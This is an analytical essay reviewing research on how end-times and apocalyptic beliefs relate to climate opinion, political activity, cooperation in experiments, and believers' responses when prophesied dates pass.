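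The idea that belief in the Second Coming makes people care less about the environment was well known among environmentalists before researchers tested it. Veldman (2019), in *The Gospel of Climate Skepticism*, traces its popularity to James Watt, President Reagan's secretary of the interior. In 1981 newspapers reported his remark that he did not know how many future generations there would be before the Lord returned. Watt did say this, but Veldman explains that in context he meant something different, and that he never used the belief to justify his management of natural resources. Al Gore and the biologist E. O. Wilson later repeated the claim with little evidence about what believers thought of the environment.

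Official doctrine was a poor guide to what people in Georgia believed. In *The Gospel of Climate Change Skepticism*, an interview with Eric Miller, Veldman instead divides them into "hot" millennialists, who watch eagerly for signs that Jesus is about to return, and "cool" ones, who believe in the return but think nobody can predict it. The cool view was far more common. One man said, "We live like he's coming today, but plan like he's coming tomorrow." Most of her interviewees rejected the idea that the end times excuse inaction, and pointed out that they had bank accounts and sent their children to college.

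Veldman did find the predicted apathy among people passionate about the end times. After an end-times sermon at a small Pentecostal church, a woman named Julie told a focus group that she didn't want polar bears to die, but that their deaths were part of the world ending "like it's supposed to". She said money spent on research was wasted because it wouldn't help. Julie's reasoning is close to Barker and Bearce's, but she put more emphasis on nobody being able to prevent the end than on how soon it would come.

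The horizon explanation requires people to accept that climate change is real and then decide it doesn't matter, but most climate skeptics Veldman met reasoned differently. Berry writes that they more often dismissed climate science as hubris or a hoax. Veldman attributes this mainly to what the sociologist Christian Smith and his colleagues called an embattled mentality, a sense that secular society is pushing Christians out of public life. People who see environmentalism as part of that hostile society have a reason to reject it however long they expect the world to last.

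Veldman also blames a political campaign. In Crews (2019), *Climate Skepticism and Evangelical Politics*, she recounts that 86 evangelical leaders signed a call for climate action in 2006. Under pressure from Republican and industry allies, other leaders on the Christian Right responded around 2008 with a media campaign that presented climate skepticism as the biblical view. Conservative evangelicals then heard the same message from religious and secular media, which she calls a "double dose" of skepticism.

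This campaign began too late to explain some of the findings. Barker and Bearce's survey took place before it, and Guth and colleagues found the link with eschatology in data from the late 1980s and early 1990s. The embattled mentality is a better candidate for explaining those earlier results, because Veldman dates it to the 1960s. She also says that evangelical media promoted business and deregulation throughout the 1980s, though they carried little anti-environmental material at the time.

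Fieldwork in one Georgia town can't show how common each kind of reasoning is nationally. People also don't always know why they hold their opinions, and someone who has become less interested in the distant future may find it easier to believe that climate science is a hoax. Veldman herself told Miller that the apathy hypothesis was "onto something", but end-times belief was too entangled with politics and culture to consider in isolation.

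### New parents as a test of time horizons

Researchers can get around the entanglement by studying something other than religion that changes how much people value the future. *Valuing the Future* (Gazmararian 2024) uses the arrival of a first child. New parents have a stake in what the world will be like when their child is old, so if time horizons affect climate opinion, their support for climate policy should rise after the birth or adoption.

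He used a survey that interviewed the same 9,500 Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014, 187 of whom became parents during that time. He matched each new parent with similar people who had no child, using traits such as age, income, marital status, religiosity and party, and compared how the two groups' views changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between people who have children and people who don't. It assumes that, without the child, the new parents' opinions would have changed in the same way as everyone else's.

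Parenthood raised support for climate action by 4.3 percentage points. A general trend in opinion is an unlikely explanation, because future parents showed no such shift before their child arrived and people who already had children did not change in the same way. The effect weakened after two to four years. The estimate depends on only about eight people (4.3% of 187).

The panel survey did not measure time horizons, so Gazmararian ran two experiments to test whether they explained its results. In the first, he asked half of 2,006 adults to think about their children, or to imagine having some. In the second, which included 1,269 parents, the treatment group wrote about their hopes for their children. Both exercises made people more willing to give something up now for a later benefit, by 0.17 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. Support for climate policy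 also rose, apparently more in the first.

His analysis attributed a modest part of the rise in policy support to longer horizons. The first experiment probably overstates the connection, because it measured both horizons and policy support by asking about sacrifices that would make "the next generation" better off. People who liked that phrase would have scored high on both. The second experiment avoided the phrase, but its result depends more on the assumption that no unmeasured trait affects both answers.

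Having a child also differs from expecting the end because it makes people care more about future years, whereas expecting the end makes them doubt those years will come. This difference doesn't matter in the simple saving model, where a discount factor and a probability have the same effect. But real people may respond differently to a lower chance of any future than to a weaker interest in it, and the effect of lengthening a horizon may not match the effect of shortening one.

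### How much the horizon explains

Gazmararian's result makes it plausible that time horizons affect climate opinion, but only by a few points. If having a first child raises support by about 4 points, believing that Jesus will return someday probably doesn't lower strong support by 12 points just by shortening people's time horizons. The two surveys used different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, much of the 12-point difference probably reflects distrust of government, doubts about climate science and a conservative religious identity that the controls only partly captured.

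The horizon explanation is strongest for people like Julie, who think the end is close and that nobody can stop it. To measure the effect among them, researchers would need to ask how soon they expect the end, adjust for political party, and compare their views on climate policy with their views on policies that bring benefits within a year or two.

End-times belief has only a small influence on national opinion, even by a generous estimate. Barker and Bearce argued that it could help block climate legislation, because most Republicans believe in the Second Coming and American institutions let a minority stop a bill. But even if the belief caused all of Pew's 11-point gap, removing it from the 39% of Americans who hold it would raise the share who consider climate change very serious by only about 4 points.

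## Voting, activism and cooperation when the end seems near

Voting, campaigning and organizing take more time than telling a pollster that the government should act on climate change, so they are a better test of whether people who expect the end give up on public life.

The horizon effect alone gives believers little reason not to vote. At the 1.7% yearly risk implied by the Adventists' answers in 2011, the world has about a 93% chance of lasting through a four-year presidential term. Even at 10% a year, the chance is about 66%. Expecting the end is more likely to reduce participation by convincing people that nothing they do in politics will matter.

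### Reluctant activists in the Moral Majority

Premillennialism gives believers reasons both to enter politics and to avoid it. In *Reluctant Warriors*, Wilcox, Linzey and Jelen (1991) studied members of the Moral Majority, a conservative Christian political organization, in Indiana and Arkansas. They found that premillennialism encouraged members to believe in a Devil who takes part in human affairs, which made them view political activity more favorably. But it also encouraged them to think such activity was futile because the millennium was coming. This produced significant cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

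A believer can think she has a duty to oppose the Devil and still expect to lose. Whether she campaigns then depends on how much she cares about doing her duty and how much she cares about winning.

Everyone in the study had already joined a political organization. The sample would have missed people whose beliefs kept them out of politics, so the study probably understates how often premillennialism leads to withdrawal. It also covers members' opinions of political activity and doesn't establish whether members with doubts were less active.

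Leaders can change which of the two attitudes prevails. Jerry Falwell, who helped organize the Moral Majority, came from a premillennialist tradition. CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, traces his activism to the way he adapted that tradition to Cold War America. Earlier in the century, according to a Christian Century review of a history by Matthew Sutton, other evangelical leaders had similarly turned the biblical instruction "Occupy till I come" into a call to occupy the nation, and campaigned for limited government and free enterprise. The doctrine didn't determine believers' politics, since African American premillennialists took a very different political path.

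Postmillennialists had a simpler reason to take part, because they thought improving society would help bring about Christ's return. The Bulwark's *How ‘Left Behind’ Got Left Behind* credits this optimism with energizing many early American reform movements. More recently, *Prepping for the Apocalypse* (Neiheisel and Djupe, 2023) argued that the older premillennialist advice to wait and pray is losing ground to more assertive theologies. If so, studies of believers from the 1980s may overstate how passive believers are now.

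### Two surveys with opposite results

Djupe (2020) reports in *The Political Implications of End Times Belief* that 35% of the 3,100 American adults he surveyed in late March 2020 agreed that we are very likely entering the prophesied end times, and that these people took part in more political activities than others did. The difference remained after he adjusted for religious tradition, worship attendance, race, age, education and gender. It appeared even among independents and was especially strong among Democrats and Republicans. These results are evidence against the idea that end-times thinking leads to apathy, which Djupe (2023) says someone asks about whenever he presents his research on apocalypticism.

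Those adjustments don't include interest in politics. Someone who follows the news closely may both see more signs of the end and take part in politics more, without the first causing the second. The survey also ran while states were locking down against the coronavirus, and Djupe thinks fear of the pandemic raised the share who agreed. Some believers in his sample may therefore have held the belief for only a few weeks.

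Churches may account for part of the extra activity. Djupe asked whether respondents had heard political leaders make any of four claims that Democrats would take away Christians' rights. End-times believers who often attended church had heard at least one more of these claims than other people, while those who didn't attend had not heard more. Hearing such warnings every week gives believers an urgent reason to act that has more to do with the next election than with the end of the world.

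People who participate more in politics don't necessarily cooperate more. Djupe points out that people who expect the other side to take away their freedoms have little reason to put effort into democratic processes. Neiheisel and Djupe find that apocalypticism is associated with anti-democratic attitudes.

A later survey found lower political participation among people with a bleak view of the future. Avery Goods, a doctoral student writing for the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies in 2025, surveyed 2,053 Americans in April 2024 and measured "apocalyptic mindset" with a five-item scale covering how dark they think America's future will be and whether the country can overcome its problems. Among those with the highest scores, motivation to vote in the presidential election was about 10% lower on average. They were also less likely to attend rallies, donate to or volunteer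 for campaigns, or talk to others about voting, and less likely to plan to do these things. The scale predicted these activities about as strongly as income did, and more strongly than age or education.

The two surveys can both be right because they measure different beliefs. Goods's scale includes a sense that problems can't be solved, so people who score high almost by definition feel they have little control. Djupe asked about prophecy, and many people who believe in it expect God's side to win. In Goods's survey, Christians scored lower than other people.

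The causation in Goods's result could also be reversed, since people who have given up on politics may conclude that the country can't fix its problems. Both surveys questioned people only once and relied on what they said they did or intended to do, so Goods doesn't know who actually voted. Neither survey measured charitable giving or volunteering outside politics, where a shorter time horizon might matter more.

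Jehovah's Witnesses are the clearest case of withdrawal from politics. In Pew Research Center's *Party affiliation among Jehovah's Witnesses by importance of religion (2014)*, 78% of the 224 Witnesses who called religion very important leaned toward neither party. But the reason they give for not voting would apply equally if the end were not near. The Christian Post quotes them as saying that avoiding political divisions keeps them united as an international brotherhood. Witnesses also expect God to replace human governments, and they put the time into preaching that other activists put into campaigns.

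### Fear of nuclear war and the few who acted

In the 1980s, many Americans who feared nuclear war agreed on what governments should do about it, but few took any action. Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. A freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers had 77% support.

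"Most people do nothing," Fiske wrote. They didn't write to their representatives, sign petitions, or join or fund antinuclear groups. She gives no percentage for those who did, but says that a "tiny fraction" of the population kept the issue constantly in mind, and that these people tended to be active. Their activism was often modest, such as writing to Congress or donating money.

This inaction is weak evidence that fear of the end discourages people, because most people do little in politics beyond voting, whatever the issue. A better test is whether people who thought war more likely did less about it. Two of the studies Fiske reviewed found the opposite, that activists thought war more likely than other people did, but a third did not. So the horizon effect Slemrod looked for in saving doesn't show up in activism.

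Activists differed from other people mainly in believing that citizens working together could prevent a nuclear war. They also thought about nuclear war more often, typically for several minutes a day, and had friends and family who supported them. Their opinions and fears were only somewhat stronger than average.

| Group | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Can people like them survive it? | Typical action |
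|---|---|---|---|
| Most Americans | No | No | Little or none |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Writing to officials, donating |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Building shelters, storing food |

Each group did what it thought could work. Fiske argues that even most Americans' inaction was not irrational if they were right that one person's activism would have no effect. Her description of survivalists has weaker support because it relies mainly on two studies, which had conflicting findings on whether survivalists thought war especially likely. Survivalists also felt they had little control over their lives in general, so their specific belief that a shelter would save them was probably the one that mattered.

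Activism may also strengthen the belief that activism works. Antinuclear activists tended to take part in other political activities, and someone who has helped win a local campaign has reason to think citizens can influence the government. Several studies found that people with more confidence in political action were more likely to say they intended to act, but people don't always do what they intend.

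The television film *The Day After* offered a rough test of whether vivid fear is enough to change people's political views or move them to act. In November 1983, it showed a national audience the aftermath of a nuclear attack, and dozens of studies followed. Viewers became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival, and both viewers and non-viewers thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks. The film didn't change how likely people thought war was, which policies they supported, or how much influence they thought they had. Congress and the White House didn't receive a flood of letters. Some people called an antinuclear telephone line or contacted campaign groups, mainly to ask for information.

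These results fit the idea that frightening people without increasing their sense of control produces little action. They don't prove it, because no comparable film tried to increase viewers' sense of control. Movements still use the prospect of catastrophe to win support. In *The Apocalypse from Below*, Davidson (2024) defends the practice and notes that it is especially common among climate activists.

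People who took the danger seriously also drew different conclusions about how to live. Fiske describes preliminary survey work that identified "hedonists", who thought the prospect of war justified immediate gratification, and "altruistic fatalists", who thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent. The hedonists reasoned as the horizon effect predicts, but the fatalists concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime.

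### The last days of an online world

Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, studied an ending that all players of the Korean online fantasy game ArcheAge faced together. It was certain to come, unlike nuclear war in 1983. Players of ArcheAge develop characters, farm, trade and fight. Before the game's launch, the developer ran a closed test from December 2011 to February 2012 and recorded what 81,174 players did. It then deleted all characters and their possessions.

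The researchers focused on 22,945 players who had logged in on at least five days. They compared each player's last day with that player's earlier days, and counted an activity as unusual if its frequency was more than two standard deviations from the player's average. About 41% of the players did something unusually often or rarely on their last day. The researchers then compared players who stayed until the end with those who had quit earlier.

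Players who stayed until the end largely stopped improving their characters. Gaining levels, changing abilities and completing quests were among the activities that fell most, as the horizon effect predicts for investment in human capital. But players who quit early cut back on the same things, so it apparently made little difference to character development whether the whole game world was ending or only the player's time in it. Some of the decline may have occurred because characters in such games usually gain levels more slowly as they advance, which would make a player's last day look unproductive compared with the first few.

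Players did not rush to spend their money, although it was about to become worthless. After the fourth week, they spent a fairly stable share of their wealth each week, with perhaps a slight fall toward the end. Kang and colleagues suggest players bought things earlier so they would have time to enjoy them.

Hostility rose among a few players but did not spread widely. The game let players kill characters of their own race but penalized it as murder. Murders became more common relative to permitted fights in about the last third of the test. Only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks, or 0.4% of everyone who took part, but many had already left by then. At least 3,150 players stayed to the end, so murderers were at most about 11% of those still playing. Some had killed throughout the test, while others became much more violent near the end.

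Killing other players was more typical of people who quit early. It was among the ten activities most likely to surge on their last day, but ranked only 48th among players who stayed. Neither group had a future in the game, so the lack of later punishment can't explain the difference. The researchers think people who quit had lost their attachment to the game, while those who stayed were loyal enough to follow its norms.

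Social activity increased instead. Players who stayed sent and received more mail, exchanged more items and formed more groups on their last day. They also made more items, since a failed attempt no longer had lasting consequences.

Players' conversation did not become gloomier. The researchers scored the words in public chat from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant), and most channels stayed around 5.4. Messages within expeditions, the game's long-term clubs, became steadily happier. Among players who stayed, the typical change on the last day was almost zero. The scores don't cover private messages, where players may have been more likely to say they were sad.

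The players had much less to lose than people who expect the real world to end. They kept their friends, could expect the game to launch later, and may have seen up to three earlier tests end in the same way. Some of the extra mail may have been goodbyes or plans to play together again. The deletion also removed both the penalties and the rewards for bad behavior, because anything a player stole would disappear.

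### How a known last round undermines cooperation

Laboratory experiments can test whether strangers cooperate when they can keep what they gain by cheating. For *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó recruited 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In one version, players who both cooperated earned 65 points each, and players who both cheated earned 35. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 100 and the other player earned 10. Students received a dollar for every 200 points.

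Suppose two students know they will play exactly four rounds. In the fourth, each earns more by cheating, whether the other cooperates (100 points instead of 65) or cheats (35 instead of 10), and there is no later round in which to punish it. Both should therefore cheat. But then good behavior in the third round can't earn any reward in the fourth, so both should cheat in the third too. The same reasoning applies to the second round and then the first. If both follow it, they earn 140 points each, although they would have earned 260 each by cooperating throughout.

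This reasoning fails when the ending is uncertain, because no round is known to be the last. In other sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round, and play continued with a probability of 3/4, which gives four rounds on average. Suppose both players cooperate until one of them cheats, and then both cheat for good. Cooperating earns 65/(1 − 3/4) = 260 points on average. Cheating earns 100 points now and an expected 105 later, or 205 in total, so cooperating is better. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least 35/65, or about 54%.

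The students behaved partly as the theory predicts. The table gives the share who cooperated in each round, excluding the first three matches, when they were still learning the game.

| Round | Exactly four rounds | 3/4 chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 34.6% |

Cooperation in a known fourth round fell almost to the level of games with only one round, where it was about 10%. Students who knew when the game would end also cooperated less in the first round. Students in both versions could expect the same number of rounds at that point, so the difference came from knowing when the game would end. Still, about a third cooperated in the first round of the four-round game, where the theory predicts that nobody will.

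Small changes in the value of the future also affected cooperation. In one version of Dal Bó's game with a 1/2 chance of another round, cooperating was worth 130 points and cheating 135, and both players cooperated only 3% of the time. When cooperating was instead worth 150 points and cheating 145, both cooperated 19% of the time.

Students needed practice to learn how a known ending undermines cooperation. In their first paid match, they cooperated 32% of the time in four-round games and 40% in games where a die roll gave play a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round. From the fourth match on, the gap was roughly twice as large, mainly because students in the four-round games had learned to cheat. People facing the end of the world would have no earlier endings to learn from, so the smaller gap from the first match is probably a better guide to their behavior.

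An undated belief resembles the game with the die, and a dated belief resembles the game with a fixed number of rounds. If two business partners deal with each other once a year, with the same payoffs as in the first version of the game, a 1.7% yearly risk that the world ends leaves them a 98.3% chance of dealing again. That is far above the 54% needed to make cooperation worthwhile, and the risk would have to reach about 46% a year before it stopped being so. A belief that the end is near but unpredictable should therefore do little to reduce ordinary cooperation.

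A predicted date for the end could do more damage to cooperation, but only if both partners believe it and each knows that the other does. A follower of Camping who thought only of money might have cheated a skeptical neighbor on May 20, 2011. Until then she had reason to keep the neighbor's trust, because the neighbor expected to be around in June and had no plan to cheat her. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, shows mathematically that cooperation can survive when each player privately knows a deadline, even if the players' deadlines are closely related. Cooperation is more vulnerable in a small group that shares a prophecy than between a believer and the skeptics around her, though the group's members may also expect God to judge them for cheating.

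This logic has little bearing on elections. The students in Dal Bó's experiment dealt anonymously with one stranger at a time and could gain less than 20 cents a round by cheating. A voter is one of millions and doesn't expect other voters to reward or punish her. The logic applies better to people who rely on each other repeatedly, such as business partners, neighbors who share work or legislators who trade votes. Researchers do not appear to have measured whether believers cooperate less in such relationships as an expected date approaches.

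## What believers do when the date passes

When a prophesied date passes, the failure can affect the finances and convictions of people who gave up jobs or savings because of it, as well as other people's trust in later warnings. Researchers have studied the effect on convictions the most, largely because of *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In that book, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group that expected a flood in December 1954.

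Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her two most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers.

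Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early on December 21, Martin announced that, according to a new message, the group had spread so much light that humanity would be spared. Members who had turned away most reporters now contacted the press themselves. The psychologists concluded that the failure had made believers recruit harder, and they attributed this to cognitive dissonance. People who have given up a great deal for a prediction find it painful to admit that it was wrong, and winning converts reassures them that it was right.

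### Kelly's search of the archives

Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines from the 1950s. He argues that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it.

The claim that recruiting increased requires that the group did little of it beforehand. The book describes only a brief effort in August and September 1954, but Kelly found much more. In April, Martin reported messages telling her to share her teachings and look for followers. According to the book, apparently nobody published Laughead's August letter about the flood, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a second letter in October. The researchers' own notes describe Martin trying to win over high school students, and Laughead and another follower pressing five teenage boys to accept that they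 were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

The psychologists also interpreted similar visits differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On December 18, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book describes this as vigorous recruiting. The saucers had already missed one appointment by then, so the psychologists could call the second visit a response to disappointment. A defender of the book could explain some of Kelly's evidence of early recruiting the same way, because it also dates from December 18 and 19. The messages from April are harder to explain this way because they came months earlier.

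Riecken also influenced the events he was supposed to be observing. Members called him Brother Henry and treated him as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that humanity would be spared.

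Riecken prompted both Laughead's speech and Martin's message, two of the most striking signs that the group kept its belief. Other observers had strengthened members' faith earlier. One of them, Elizabeth Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy.

The group soon broke up. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and 24 volumes of her later teachings neither describe nor defend the failed prediction. The evidence doesn't fully support Kelly's description of this as recanting. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which reinterprets the prediction instead of admitting it failed. Martin's later silence shows she stopped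 promoting the prediction, but she may still have believed some version of it.

The evidence supports only a modest version of the original claim. Members defended the prediction for at least a few days, and Martin and the Laugheads continued to believe in messages from space, but there is little evidence that the failed prediction made the group recruit harder. Even without Riecken's interference, the group would be a poor basis for a general theory. At least seven researchers and observers had joined it before the date, and by the book's count, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, were heavily committed members.

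Some readers think Kelly goes too far. The blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks he has completely overturned the older view. In an online discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one commenter suspected him of exaggerating the gap between the book and reality, though the commenter had read neither the book nor the files.

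### Other groups that missed a date

Studies of other groups mostly contradict the claim about recruiting. Kelly cites a 1962 study that did not replicate it in a Pentecostal group, and a 1983 study of a Baha'i group that lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after its prediction failed. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt their recruiting.

Scholars disagree more about whether groups survive. J. Gordon Melton, in a 1985 review, and Lorne Dawson, in a 1999 review, concluded that many do. Kelly objects that surviving groups are easier to find and study than defunct ones. Suppose ten groups set dates and seven dissolve. If historians hear about all three survivors but only one of the seven, they will think 75% survive when the true share is 30%. Kelly also reports that of Melton's five examples of survival, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members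 and one is impossible to verify. Still, the Adventists and the Witnesses both have roots in movements that missed dates, and both now have millions of members.

### New dates after 2011 and 2025

Harold Camping's followers had turned down as much as $500 payable after May 21, 2011, the date he had prophesied. When the prophecy failed, they began revising it within hours. Augenblick and colleagues downloaded 1,538 posts from an online forum about the prophecy, covering the month before the date and the month after.

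Camping had taught that the Rapture would begin at sunset in the time zone that includes New Zealand. Two hours after that time passed, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. Members endorsed the idea in eight other posts over the next few hours. When midnight passed too, someone pointed out that the theory did not account for daylight saving time, which might allow another hour. Members continued to agree on new times, usually within a day, until Camping announced on May 23 that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

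The first revision could have been reasonable for someone who had been almost certain. Suppose a follower gave a 90% chance to Camping's exact time, 8% to a small timing error and 2% to the whole prophecy being wrong. Once the exact time passed, a small error would be four times as likely as a false prophecy, so she should still have been 80% sure that the Rapture was about to happen. But each further failure should have reduced her confidence, and anyone who remained just as sure through several new times was probably protecting the belief.

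The forum can't show how many followers lost their faith, because people who gave up could stop posting. Augenblick and colleagues report that a large share of members conceded the date might have been wrong, or the judgment might have been invisible, but remained sure that God and Judgment Day were real. The posts record how members explained the failure to each other, so they can't show whether members tried harder to recruit. Camping stopped making predictions after October 21, his date for the destruction of the world, also passed, according to Pulse Nigeria (2025).

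Joshua Mhlakela, a South African preacher, has kept setting new dates. In a podcast interview posted in June 2025, he said Jesus had told him that he would come for his church on September 23 and 24. Beck and Selk, in *If you’re reading this, the rapture probably didn’t happen. (Again.)*, describe how the prediction spread through hundreds of TikTok videos and large Facebook groups. According to ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Who Gave New Rapture Dates Is ‘One of the Biggest Scumbags’* (2025), when the prediction failed, Mhlakela told followers to add 13 days to allow for the older Julian calendar, which moved the date to October 6 and 7.

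A year later he predicted the Rapture for October 12 and 13 (IBTimes UK, *Pastor Tells His Audience 'You Are About to See the Lord'*, 2026). He explained the earlier failures by saying that God had delayed judgment to give people more time to repent (Melore, *Pastor who sparked doomsday panic claims the Rapture is just DAYS away*, 2026), an explanation that could excuse any number of missed dates.

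Some people who had promoted Mhlakela's prediction gave it up instead. Complex's *Preachers Who Promoted Claim Rapture Was Coming Apologize After It Didn’t Happen* quotes pastor King Salemigwe as saying he had simply believed a man who claimed to have heard from Jesus. The evangelist Tilahun Desalegn apologized to anyone he had let down and promised never to discuss the Rapture publicly again. Both men had endorsed someone else's vision, so they could admit the mistake without denying a revelation of their own.

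Believers can also prepare for failure by separating their faith from the date, so that they can keep the faith if the date proves wrong. Religion News Service's *RaptureTok shows how TikTok amplifies extreme corners of faith* (2025) quotes Hannah Gallman, a Louisiana woman who expected the Rapture that week, as saying, "My faith is in Jesus and not in a date".

### What believers lost

There is much less evidence about money, and most of it comes from individual cases. The Laugheads' losses in 1954 are among the best documented. Kelly reports that Charles Laughead lost his job shortly before the predicted flood because he had promoted Martin's teachings too aggressively. After the date passed, a court took custody of the couple's youngest daughter because of accusations that he was insane. An observer later reported hearing that the Laugheads had sold their Michigan home. The couple lost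 the job and custody of their daughter because of how other people reacted to their beliefs, not because they gave them up thinking they would no longer need them.

Some of Camping's followers spent their savings or left jobs because they expected no future, but Augenblick and colleagues could not find out how much they lost or how many recovered. The lasting cost would depend on what they gave up. Skipping one year of pension contributions in a 40-year career reduces the total by roughly a fortieth, but someone who empties the account at 60 has little time to rebuild it.

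Most reports about the September 2025 prediction repeat what people said in videos. Relevant Magazine's *ChristianTok Is Convinced the Rapture Is Happening Tomorrow* (2025) reported that Desalegn had sold his car. A Guardian article excerpted in Briefly's *It's prime time for rapture talk* described believers "claiming" to have sold cars or asked their employers for "eternity leave". The Jerusalem Post, citing Politico, said some had reportedly quit their jobs and moved to other states. Some of these claims may have been jokes. Beck and Selk thought comedians and people seeking traffic were arguably promoting the prediction as much as true believers were.

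Gallman's case shows how such stories can mislead. She announced that week that she had lost her job, and Religion News Service reports that her employer fired her. According to Salon (2025), she also said the September date confirmed she had been right to leave her dream job a year earlier. She had left that job months before Mhlakela's interview appeared, so his prediction can't have been the reason she left.

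The wording of news reports also became firmer over time. The day after the predicted Rapture, The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn’t) Know It* (2025) said that some users had "supposedly sold their homes and cars". In October 2026, Melore wrote in the Daily Mail that Mhlakela had convinced "scores of believers" to sell homes and cars and even quit jobs. The firmer wording is better evidence only if someone checked the sales or counted the people. Some believers probably made major sacrifices, but these reports can't establish how many.

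### Whether outsiders stop listening

Critics were mocking Gallman before September 23, and a TikTok account that collected videos like hers had gained 11,000 followers within days, according to Religion News Service. These people had never believed the prophecy, so their ridicule isn't evidence that a failed date reduces public trust. A better test would be to follow people who took a warning seriously and then saw it fail.

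Failed climate forecasts are more relevant, because many people who hear them have some trust in the science behind them. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe. According to a Carnegie Mellon University press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the review collected 79 predictions going back to 1970, and the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe by the end of 2020. About 43% of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty. Scientists acknowledged uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in fewer than half. Forecasts that gave a date without any uncertainty produced more search results, so the public was more likely to come across the most confident predictions.

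Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts make people less willing to believe later warnings. That is plausible, but they counted forecasts and search results and did not measure anyone's trust.

The list of failures is also an imperfect measure of how good the forecasters were. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so survivors would see only failures. This doesn't apply to floods or collapsing ecosystems, which leave witnesses. But some of the warnings were conditional. Prince Charles, for example, warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted. A deadline for action can pass without visible disaster even if the warning was right.

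Rode and Fischbeck also conclude that the apocalypse is always about 20 years away, because forecasts looked an average of 22 years ahead before 2000 and 21 years ahead afterward. The individual forecasts varied widely. Only 11 date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones must have expired by the end of 2020. More than half of the later forecasts therefore looked less than about 20 years ahead, and many of the others must have looked much further.

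In theory, a forecaster should lose more trust over a failed prediction the more confident they were in it. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a forecaster is competent, and that an incompetent forecaster's predicted disasters happen 5% of the time. If the forecaster gives a disaster a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the listener's estimate that the forecaster is competent should fall from 50% to about 10%. If the forecaster had given it only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 46%. Real listeners may be less forgiving, particularly if they remember the predicted disaster but not the stated odds.

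## A 2026 survey: the kind of ending people expect

In one survey, Americans who believed in end-times prophecy took part in politics more than other people, while in another, those with a dark view of the country's future took part less. This may be because behavior depends on what kind of ending people expect, not only on whether they expect one. Billet, White and colleagues tested this idea in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026) by measuring five separate beliefs about the end of the world and comparing them with people's responses to threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

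### Five beliefs instead of one

The researchers developed their questionnaire in six pilot studies of 2,079 people in Canada and the United States, then surveyed 1,409 American adults in mid-2025. They preregistered the main survey by publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search the results afterward for whatever looks significant.

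The 25-item End of World Beliefs Scale gives each person five scores. Closeness is how soon they expect the end. Human cause is how far they think humans will cause it, for example through nuclear war or climate change, and divine cause is how far they think God or another supernatural force will. Personal control is how much influence they think they have over the outcome. Emotional valence is how good or bad they think the end will ultimately be. Someone who expects God to restore the Earth would score high on valence, while someone who expects nuclear war to kill everyone would score low.

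The survey scores human and divine cause separately because a person can believe in both. Muslims had the highest average on all five dimensions, including both human and divine cause, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). Evangelicals scored highest among the Christian groups on closeness, divine cause and a positive view of the end. Nonreligious people scored lowest on closeness and divine cause, but were about as likely as everyone else to think humans could cause a global catastrophe.

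The five scores also differed from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death. The difference from fatalism is useful because fatalism was a serious alternative explanation for the link between fear of nuclear war and low saving in 1990. But the scores can't capture everything people mean by the end of the world. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilization, and others the destruction of the planet by something like a comet.

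### Who expects the end in their lifetime

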